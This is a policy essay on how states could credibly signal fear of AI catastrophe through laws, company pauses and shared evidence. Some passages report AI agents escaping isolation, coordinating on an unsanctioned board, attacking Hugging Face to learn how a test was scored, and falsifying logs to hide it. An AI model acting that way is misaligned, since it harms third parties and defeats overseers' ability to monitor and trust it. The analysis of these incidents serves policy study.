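The theory assumes that receivers recognise costly signals. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible*, pointed out that historical cases rarely show whether they do, because other influences are also present. Quek therefore had people play signaling games online and in a laboratory, and randomly gave some senders a stronger resolve to fight. Those senders were more likely to pay a sunk cost, but receivers were just as likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid.

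A gap like this would change how much a frightened government was willing to give up to send the signal. If it thought its rival had only an even chance of understanding the signal, its expected gain from sending it would fall from 105 to 52.5. It would then refuse to give up 60, and a rival that expected any frightened government to give up that much would wrongly conclude that it was unafraid.

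In December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly", and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

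| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low sunk, tied-hands and installment costs were no more convincing than no cost. Their scores were slightly lower, but the differences could be due to chance. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low. Quek suggests that people find it reasonable to believe a sender who can recover its money by keeping its word. High sunk and tied-hands costs were more convincing than no cost, but the difference for high installment costs was not statistically significant.

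The "no cost" scores should be about the same in all four rows, since none of the threats cost anything, yet they range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the scenarios evidently affected people's answers, and this gap is larger than the whole effect of tying hands. The participants were also outside observers judging a threat of war, so the experiment does not show whether a promise to hold back would be as convincing. Yoder's account gives reason to expect that it would be less convincing.

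Limited evidence suggests that officials react to costly signals much as the general public does. Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands made threats more credible. Quek reports that this elite sample responded much as a national sample did. The sunk-cost finding conflicts with the 2016 games, in which paying a sunk cost made no difference. This may be because the survey participants judged a described signal, whereas the players in the games had to decide whether to give way.

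### Early proposals for AI

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. They published it through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, a research group at Georgetown University. Its examples include:

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
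| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing rules, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now, but recoverable | Models that people can interpret more easily, alternative system designs |

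CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. That definition fits tying hands but not sunk costs, which a state bears whether or not it backs down.

The table shows costs a state could take on, but an observer also needs to know whether they would deter an unafraid state. Many of the examples also bring benefits, which lower their net cost. Suppose a testing facility costs a government 60 in the two-state model but brings in 40 through more reliable products. The net cost is 20, well below the 51.5 needed to deter an unafraid government. A policy statement costs nothing unless somebody punishes the government for ignoring it. Accounting for chips looks more promising, because an unafraid government that planned to race in secret would have much more to hide.

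The brief examines three areas: military AI and autonomous weapons, American efforts to promote AI that respects democratic values, and companies' release of large language models. It warns that the American efforts may offend partners who do not share those values and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy. Governments can also send signals they did not intend. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may judge costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries. A company may see delaying a model as a large sacrifice, while a foreign ministry may see an ordinary product delay. Openness that would reassure a rival can also conflict with privacy and security. The brief recommends that governments include signals in crisis exercises and discuss them with rivals in advance, so that each side has some idea how the other will interpret them.

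A new government can undo its predecessor's promises. In December 2023 Daniels wrote an article, summarised in CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), that used President Biden's executive order on AI to stress the importance of clear signals. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Fearon had warned, in a passage quoted by Yoder, that promises made over a long period are hard to attach to one leader because "leaders and circumstances change over time". A Chinese official who had counted the order as evidence of American fear would have had to reassess that fear fifteen months after Biden signed it.

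## Binding one's own laboratories as proof of fear

President Trump could revoke Biden's order on AI in a day because this needed only his signature. A statute takes longer to repeal, and one that restricts a country's own AI companies also reduces that country's chance of winning the AI race. Self-binding, a government's use of domestic law or institutions to restrict its own AI development, therefore looks like good evidence of fear. A minister can call AI catastrophic and lose nothing, but a government that forbids its best laboratory to train its next model has to answer to investors, generals and voters. The strength of the evidence depends on how much a government that was not afraid would lose by passing the same law.

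### Five ways to restrain a laboratory

| Instrument | What it costs the state | What a rival can see | How fast the state can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing: developers need permission to train or release a model | Delay, and any model the regulator refuses | The statute and any published refusals | Overnight, if the regulator starts approving everything |
| Mandatory outside evaluation | Weeks or months for each model, and some exposure of secrets | Whatever the evaluators publish | Within weeks, by replacing the evaluators |
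| Limits on training runs | The models its laboratories could have built | Large data centres, but not what runs on them | On repeal, though a long training run then takes months |
| Incident reporting | Staff time and embarrassment | Only the reports the government releases | Quickly, by ceasing to enforce the duty |
| Liability for harm | Compensation, if harm occurs | Court judgments | Slowly for past harm, because lawsuits continue |

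A foreign government can read any of these laws, but it cannot easily see how strictly officials apply them. A licensing agency that approves every application puts almost no burden on its country, and from abroad it may look the same as a strict agency whose applicants all deserved approval.

Costs that arise only after an accident look small to a government that does not expect one. Suppose a law in the two-state model makes a state pay compensation if it races alone and causes a catastrophe. An unafraid state puts the chance of that at 4%, so the compensation would have to reach 850 to cancel the 34 it gains by racing ahead of a rival that has slowed. That is nearly three times what the catastrophe would cost the state, and no company could pay it. A frightened state puts the chance at 24%, so it expects to pay more, but it already prefers to slow. Liability therefore weighs most on the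 state that needs it least, and a state that accepted it without limit would be showing confidence rather than fear.

Outside evaluation has a milder form of the same weakness, because a government that expects its models to pass the tests expects only a short delay. Incident reporting demands even less of a government, though it can be valuable for other reasons. After the escapes of summer 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary company reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory ones, with a power to investigate. A cap on training runs is a far greater sacrifice for an unafraid state, which gives up models it believes are safe and valuable, while a frightened state gives up models it would rather nobody built.

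### Why a binding law does not prove fear

Even a law with a heavy penalty may be weak evidence of motive. With tied hands, a penalty above 34 is enough to make an unafraid sender keep a promise to slow. That sender would also gladly write the penalty into law, because it prefers a joint slowdown to a race. A frightened sender gains more from the same law, but both would pass it. The receiver can therefore be confident that the sender will slow, but it learns nothing about whether the sender is afraid.

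This result depends on the sender expecting its rival to follow. If a law with a penalty of 40 applies whatever the rival does, passing it is much like slowing first. A frightened sender would still pass the law if it thought the rival had more than a 14% chance of following. An unafraid sender, which would break the law and accept the penalty if the rival raced, would need a chance of about 70%. A government that bound itself when most observers expected its rival to keep racing would therefore give good evidence of fear.

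Legislators are likely to insist that any law restricting their own laboratories include an escape clause that lifts the restriction if the rival speeds up. With that clause, a state that does not fear catastrophe would pass the law too, since it risks very little: the worst outcome is the race it would have had anyway. The clause therefore makes the law politically possible but removes most of its value as proof of fear.

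A rival that fears AI catastrophe needs proof only that the sender is restraining its laboratories, because the rival gains from slowing down alongside the sender whatever the sender's reasons, much as NATO gained from the departure of Soviet tanks.

If a state restricts its own AI laboratories by law to show that it fears catastrophe, a rival that does not share this fear would still race, so the law would only leave the first state vulnerable. The law also gives the rival no reason to think AI is more dangerous if an unworried government would have passed it too.

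The sender's motive also matters if the law might not last. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 20% chance that the sender is frightened and would slow with or without a law. A receiver that estimates *p* at 0.3 will slow if the sender is more than 27% likely to slow, so it needs only a 9% chance that the law would restrain an unafraid government. A receiver that estimates *p* at 0.2 needs the sender to be 67% likely to slow, so the law must have a 58% chance of restraining an unafraid government. A less worried receiver therefore needs either a sturdier law or some proof that the sender would slow without it.

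### Other reasons for holding a laboratory back

A government may restrain its AI companies for reasons unconnected with catastrophe, and in China the obvious one is political control. Inspecting a laboratory's training data, for example, could serve either censorship or safety. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that year's stricter enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. In *2026*, David Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese documents on his blog, calls talk of an AI doomsday a distraction and thinks Chinese leaders are asking how AI can help them build a country that follows Xi Jinping Thought.

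A law's exemptions often show whether a government fears losing control of AI or wants to control what the public reads. A censor has little interest in a powerful model that never leaves the laboratory, because the public never reads its output, but a government that feared loss of control might consider it among the most worrying systems in the country.

Established companies may also want regulation because small competitors cannot afford an expensive licence. China Daily suspected that the American executives who called for a slowdown were seeking favourable policies at home. The thresholds in a law help to test this suspicion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Utah bill would have placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. A company hoping to shut out newcomers would have asked for heavier duties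 on small developers instead.

A laggard gives up less by slowing down than a leader does. In the two-state model, an unafraid state with an even chance of winning loses 44.5 if it slows while its rival races, as its payoff falls from 32.5 to −12. With one chance in four of winning, it loses only 20.75. With no chance, it gains 3, since one racer is less dangerous than two. A strict law in a country without leading laboratories is therefore weak evidence of fear, even if it is a good law.

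A secret state project is the hardest explanation to rule out. A government could impose severe limits on its companies, move their best engineers to a military laboratory and lose very little, while its rival slowed down. The Soviet Union similarly used Biopreparat's civilian appearance to hide work on biological weapons.

Before the American election of 2024, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers and governments will cut corners on safety unless they have evidence that others are taking care. By benign he means that a project is not a significant danger to outsiders. Outsiders should be confident that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves steal a dangerous model, is not planning deliberate harm, and describes its risks and uses completely and accurately.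 If its plans changed, outsiders should see signs early enough to respond.

Brundage sees domestic regulation as part of the answer, partly because if the law makes every company disclose the same information, no single company has to take the commercial risk of going first. He also wants governments to track computing power, because outsiders will always suspect that a large organisation may be hiding another project. He proposes rewards for whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose a secret data centre or a company that deliberately shows auditors the wrong model. The American securities regulator already pays people who report financial fraud. Brundage warns that a badly designed scheme could encourage informants to leak dangerous technology or make up offences, and could put people inside military projects at great risk.

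He accepts that armed forces might learn how to prove that their AI was benign and then choose not to, because they wanted to look threatening or keep their freedom of action. His standard covers intentions as well as restraint. But an unworried government could meet it, so meeting it would not prove fear either.

### Patell and Guest on restraint by the winner

A rival may worry less about how fast the United States builds advanced AI than about what it would do after winning. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are not sure that AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its owner could get its way in every kind of contest indefinitely. But a rival might attack first if it thought AI could provide one and expected the United States to use it to "trample" the rival, meaning to threaten its survival. By restraint they mean convincing adversaries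 that the United States would not trample them even if it easily could.

Two problems make that difficult. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to matter today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. In the two-state model, if the prize turned out to be worth 200 instead of 100, an unafraid state would gain 80 by racing alone, and a penalty of 40 would no longer deter it. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government may change its mind or lose an election, and power may itself make leaders more aggressive.

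Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs work badly in the case they study, because the insincere state gains more from being believed than the sincere one does. Avoiding a war gives the insincere state the chance to dominate everyone later, so it will match any sacrifice a sincere state would make. Installment costs fail for the same reason. With professed fear, by contrast, the sincere state usually gains more from being believed.

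Tying hands can work, but it does not reveal who is sincere. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a restrained and an aggressive America both make the pledge and keep it if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from trampling. The two types behave differently only in an unusual case, where the aggressive one would rather fight early than keep its word or break it and accept the penalty. The model concerns a different kind of promise, but its result matches what happens to a slowdown law with a penalty above 34.

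The paper is less convincing on changes of mind. In an appendix, the rival attacks if the chance of America turning aggressive, multiplied by the harm of trampling, exceeds the cost of war. This assumes that a newly aggressive government would break the pledge. But a penalty that can stop a government that was aggressive from the start would also stop one that became aggressive later. The danger is real if the new government wants dominance more than the penalty was designed for, or if it can cancel the penalty, as a legislature that has bound itself by statute usually can.

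Patell and Guest do not score their measures, but they sort them into those that Washington could start now and those that depend on future technology. They judge diplomacy too cheap to persuade anyone alone, though it helps governments to negotiate stronger commitments and to notice when a rival is losing trust. Their other near-term proposals include:

- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer intends its AI to behave
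- appointing officials with a record of restraint
- giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons that come out of AI research
- requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike

They expect any one of these to be inadequate but think several together might reassure an adversary. But the details could defeat the purpose. A 2014 bill on war powers defined significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might meet neither condition. New rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might infer that such weapons were close.

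Patell and Guest consider reducible costs some of the more promising costly signals. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and switches that would cut power to military data centres if the United States struck first. Both doubt that Washington would agree to any of this today. A country strong enough to overpower its rivals might take its chips back, and it could build new systems without these restrictions.

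They also answer the objection that reassuring an adversary is a concession, arguing that it would serve American interests because even a war that the United States was likely to win would be extremely costly. They do not claim that restraint is the best strategy, and they think it would probably not fully reassure a rival already certain that America would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. Real rivals are less certain, and a rival that expected to catch up eventually would need reassurance for only a limited time.

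### What the law requires now

No major AI power has adopted anything as strong as these proposals. Its companies can still train models of any size.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties and penalties | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers that offer models in the EU, with the heaviest duties presumed above 10²⁵ computing operations in training | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Military and national security uses |
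| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Any licence to train or release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Any licence to train or release |
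| China's Interim Measures for generative AI | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessments and filings for some services, rules on training data and content | Models that the public cannot use |

California's law has been in force since the start of 2026 (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). Its maximum fine is tiny compared with contracts like Anthropic's $35 billion purchase of computing power from Lambda. A government that did not fear an AI catastrophe could easily accept such a law, so passing it is weak evidence of fear. The law may still make accidents harder to hide.

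The European rules are more demanding. A company with annual sales of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules and to order a company to withdraw a model from the market. But few of the companies with the heaviest duties are European, so the EU gives up much less of its own chance in the race than the United States would by passing the same law. Companies outside Europe can also keep racing with models they do not sell there.

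Chinese regulators can inspect a service's training data and algorithms, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express. But the rules exempt models that the public cannot use, and none gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory while it trains a model. China's updated safety framework asks developers to check safety during training, but it is not binding. Zhao added that the system is weaker when companies release a model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run it, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The exemption for models that the public cannot use fits a concern with political control better than a fear of losing control of AI, though a government could hold both concerns and have legislated for only one.

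On 3 November 2026 an official of China's planning agency said it was speeding up legislation covering AI from development to use, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a South Korean report. He said developers should disclose safety risks, accidents and vulnerabilities. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese report, adds that companies would get transition periods and room to experiment. A binding duty to disclose accidents inside laboratories would be better evidence of concern about loss of control than any labelling rule.

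A Chinese proposal of 16 October could cost companies more. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, describes a draft list of 40 technologies subject to export controls, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at escaping sandboxes or copying itself. Companies would need a licence to export models that have at least two trillion parameters, were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or are in the top ten of a major ranking. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies already have to register such exports while officials consider the draft.

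Restricting open models could hurt Chinese companies, which have won users abroad by giving their models away, but the draft is at least as consistent with a wish to keep valuable technology as with a fear of catastrophe. It would let a laboratory build a system that escapes sandboxes and keep it at home, where it could still get out of control. It also covers translation systems for languages spoken in China, and Beijing has used the same catalogue for rare earths, where China's dominance gives it power over foreign buyers.

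The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on advanced AI, and its executive branch has worked against states that pass their own laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a December 2025 order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House called Utah's bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. A Chinese observer could reasonably treat California's law as evidence of opinion in California, and as a law that Washington might try to overturn.

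Congress may still pass the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one sponsor was rewriting it to add audits and disclosure for AI that helps to build its own successors, and to leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah bill's author, Doug Fiefia, opposed a separate proposal to block state laws for three years at a December debate, saying that three years "is a lifetime in AI."

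### When a company stops by itself

AI companies paused some of their work while governments were still debating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down: its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet.

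Patell and Guest suggest that Beijing might take such pauses as American signals because Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Global Times had also quoted experts who thought the companies calling for a slowdown and the officials refusing one were working together to contain China. If rivals do not distinguish between a company and its government, a company's restraint might reassure them.

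But a company's pause shows what a state will do only if the state ordered the pause or would defend it, and Washington did neither. Trump rejected a slowdown in the same month as OpenAI's second pause. Earlier in the year, the defence department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" over its limits on military use, according to the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*. Rivals have little reason to credit a government with a company's caution when that government punishes the company for such limits. One company's pause also does not stop its American competitors, and a rival state deciding whether to race has to predict what all of them will do.

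OpenAI's September pause was also short. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives a length equal to about 6% of the six and a half months by which 80,000 Hours estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones. The company used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and repaired the flaws they found. A company that did not fear catastrophe would also pause to repair its security after an escape, particularly if it had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

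Outsiders could not tell at the time whether the pause was still in effect. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. A Chinese official relying on its announcements could have believed for three weeks that training was still paused. In an earlier review, outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses, and they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

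A company can also withdraw a promise faster than a legislature can repeal a law. Anthropic's safety policy once bound it to pause development if its safeguards fell short, but the company removed that commitment in a February 2026 rewrite, as the forum post *Comprehension Decay Went Live This Week* noted. A commentary from the National University of Singapore made a related complaint about Anthropic's call for a wider pause, asking what research would have to achieve before development could resume and who would verify it.

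OpenAI answered both questions for itself in September. If a federal agency had held the power to decide when training could restart, Beijing would have learned something about the American government from even an eleven-day pause. The agency would have had to choose between OpenAI's schedule and its own doubts about the repairs, and its choice might have depended on how frightened the government was.

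## Sharing evidence that a rival can check

A government with alarming test results can show them to its rival instead of asking the rival to trust its word. If the rival can check the results, sharing them is not cheap talk, because a government that had found nothing alarming could not do the same.

### Why silence can give a state away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately studied sellers who can prove how good their product is. These sellers can keep quiet but cannot lie, because buyers can check their claims. The seller of the best product proves its quality. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has something worse, so the seller of the next-best product also does better by proving its quality. The same reasoning applies to each seller in turn until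 only the seller of the worst product has no reason to speak, so buyers can treat silence as an admission that the product is the worst.

A state that wants to slow its rival gains from disclosing alarming evidence, much as a seller gains from disclosing that its product is good. Suppose in the two-state model that the sender's laboratories have run a test. The rival thinks the result is equally likely to put *p*, the probability of catastrophe if both race, at 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.3, so its initial estimate is the average, 0.15. A sender whose result was 0.3 publishes it, since a more frightened rival needs less persuading to slow. The rival then takes silence to mean one of the other three results, which average 0.1, so a sender with 0.15 publishes too. The remaining two results average 0.075, so a sender with 0.1 also publishes. A government that warns of catastrophe but publishes no evidence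 therefore reveals that its result was 0.05.

The argument works only if the rival knows that the evidence exists, can check it, and knows which way the sender wants to shift the rival's beliefs. The sender must also be able to disclose the evidence with little expense or harm to itself. AI makes all four conditions harder to meet.

A rival often doesn't know what evidence exists. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye showed that managers can hide bad news if investors are unsure whether the managers have any news. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the sender never ran the test. Senders with results of 0.05 and 0.1 can now keep quiet and be mistaken for senders that have no result, and silence leaves the rival's estimate at 0.125 instead of 0.05. An insincere government could therefore profess fear and claim that its tests were unfinished. The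 claim would be plausible because companies hold most of the results and their governments may not have seen them. In October 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, to make recommendations within 120 days. VOA expects it to review how the country reports AI incidents (*US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*).

Disclosure can also hurt the sender. A record of how a model escaped shows how capable the model is, and perhaps how to build or attack one like it. Robert Verrecchia found in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that a company will keep moderately good news to itself if publishing it would help competitors. In the two-state model, suppose that publishing the evidence cuts a frightened sender's chance of winning from one in two to one in four. If the evidence persuades the rival to slow down, the sender gets 25.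 If the rival races anyway, the sender gets −72.5, compared with −55 if it had kept quiet. It will publish only if it thinks the evidence has more than about an 18% chance of persuading the rival. A frightened government that thought it couldn't persuade its rival would publish nothing, just as an unworried one would.

Revealing the evidence might even invite an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating AI. A government that feared sabotage would hesitate to reveal that its best model had outwitted its engineers. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article on their theory, warns that such governments would also have reason to publish false information understating their progress. It adds that watching a rival's laboratories closely enough to judge them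 is hard to distinguish from stealing their secrets.

The receiver should also assume that withheld evidence is reassuring if it suspects feigned fear, and alarming if it suspects feigned confidence. A receiver that doesn't know which pretence would help the sender can't tell how to interpret the sender's silence. People may be too trusting of silence anyway. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had players choose whether to reveal a number or hide it. Senders tended to hide low numbers, and the players who received nothing guessed too high.

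### Logs, tests and joint evaluations

Three kinds of evidence about dangerous AI can be at least partly checkable by a foreign government.

| Evidence | What a rival can check | How a sender could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident logs | Whether they match the victim's own records | Release only the alarming parts, or edit entries before anyone copies them |
| Tests that others can repeat | Whether the same model behaves the same way | Publish one bad run out of hundreds, or write instructions that push the model to misbehave |
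| Joint evaluations | Whatever its own technicians see | Bring a weaker model, or one trained to behave well or badly for the occasion |

Some of these tricks have technical remedies. An operator can publish a hash of a log, a short code computed from the file, and later prove that nobody has altered the log since. But the hash does not show that the log was complete or accurate to begin with. Engineers can use the same method to confirm that the model being inspected is the one a company named, though the company may have a more advanced model elsewhere.

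Selective reporting is harder to spot than forgery because the published run is genuine. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a laboratory that runs it 200 times has about an 87% chance of seeing this at least once. Reporting one such run without mentioning the others would badly exaggerate the risk to a foreign reader. The reader needs to know the number of attempts and the exact instructions given to the model, which a sincere government has little reason to withhold unless they would help an attacker.

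A test may be the safest thing to share. If Washington gives Beijing a good test of whether AI models try to escape, Chinese engineers can run it on their own models, and neither side has to reveal its best system. The results would be new evidence, unlike the Soviet nuclear-winter calculations that used American climate models and smoke estimates. The Chinese engineers would still need to check that the test was not designed to make any model look dangerous.

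Evidence about a weakness in the rival's own systems is easier for the rival to check. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* describes a small team of programmers in California who said they had used AI to build a worm, or self-spreading program, that could compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. WeChat's owner could confirm the claim if it had the code. A government that handed over such code would give up a weapon, because the owner would repair the flaw, so the disclosure would also be a costly signal.

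### What the Hugging Face break-in could prove

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and in August it published a technical report. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also published their own findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

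A foreign government could rely on parts of this account without trusting OpenAI. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as responsible, and it had no obvious reason to help OpenAI look either careless or frightened. Hugging Face also had its own records, which mattered because the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster.

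Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI whose weights anyone can download. Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian report relaying Reuters, says that American models with more restricted access had proved less useful for the work. Using a Chinese model did not give Beijing the evidence, because a company can run such a model on its own computers. But a Chinese laboratory that obtained the records could repeat the analysis with the same model.

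Beijing would have to trust the Americans on the most important point, that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The traces on a victim's servers may look the same whether an agent escaped or its operator sent it. Only the operator has the instructions, and the outside investigators presumably depended on OpenAI for much of what they saw. METR and Redwood are American organisations known for warning about AI, so a reader who thought the whole industry was feigning fear would not find them neutral.

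The admission is still fairly good evidence, because it embarrassed OpenAI and contributed to its decision to slow its training. The order of events also fits Grossman and Milgrom's argument. Once Hugging Face announced the intrusion, outsiders knew that somebody held an explanation, so silence became risky for OpenAI. If the agents had escaped without attacking anyone, outsiders would not have known to ask.

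Australia was better placed than China to check a similar episode. It later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and it could look for traces of this in its own systems. It would still have needed OpenAI's records to learn why the agent was there.

Incidents like these can change a government's estimate of the danger. Suppose a receiver in the model thinks there is a 20% chance that *p* is 0.3 and an 80% chance that it is 0.05, an average of 0.1. If such an incident is twice as likely when the danger is high, one incident raises the average to about 0.13. A second, independent one raises it to 0.175, past the 0.16 at which an unafraid receiver begins to consider holding back. Two incidents at the same company would count for less, because one faulty safeguard could explain both. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told AFP in a report carried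 by Hürriyet Daily News that incidents acting as "warning shots" had helped to move AI up China's list of priorities. But no log can prove that the sender will slow down, so a frightened receiver still needs other assurance.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and these were still the only such talks as of May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the Geneva talks mainly as a way to steady relations, while the Americans wanted to manage specific risks.

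In September 2026, the two governments agreed to resume their AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, had already held a first session on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements after Xi's visit to Washington. Both promised another exchange of views by or in November and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference in wording is that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing called it "AI".

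In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Report.az, an Azerbaijani news site citing the official text, reports that each side would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

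Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. On 20 November Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. jacquesthibs noted that China's record of the meeting was short and added little. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the two negotiating teams' next session.

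The channel's value depends largely on what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

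*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed what the governments needed to decide in the November talks: what made a risk major, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would follow if one of them failed to report. It attributed the delay in settling these details to a lack of time in September.

The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries agree on terms for AI risks and on levels of response. Shared terms would help because officials can use "loss of control" for anything from a chatbot that breaks censorship rules to an agent that copies itself abroad. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has suggested borrowing the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society.

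Response levels would do more to discourage exaggeration if each level carried duties for the state that declared it. Without duties, the levels would be cheap talk about how alarmed a government felt. At a low level, a government might only have to notify its rival. At a higher one it might have to hand over technical records, and at the highest, suspend similar systems while its rival did the same. In the two-state model, an unafraid state might still exaggerate to reach the highest level, because a joint slowdown gives it 50 and a race gives it 32.5. But it would have to slow down too, so it would lose the payoff of 84 that makes feigning fear so tempting.

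### Reporting one's own accidents

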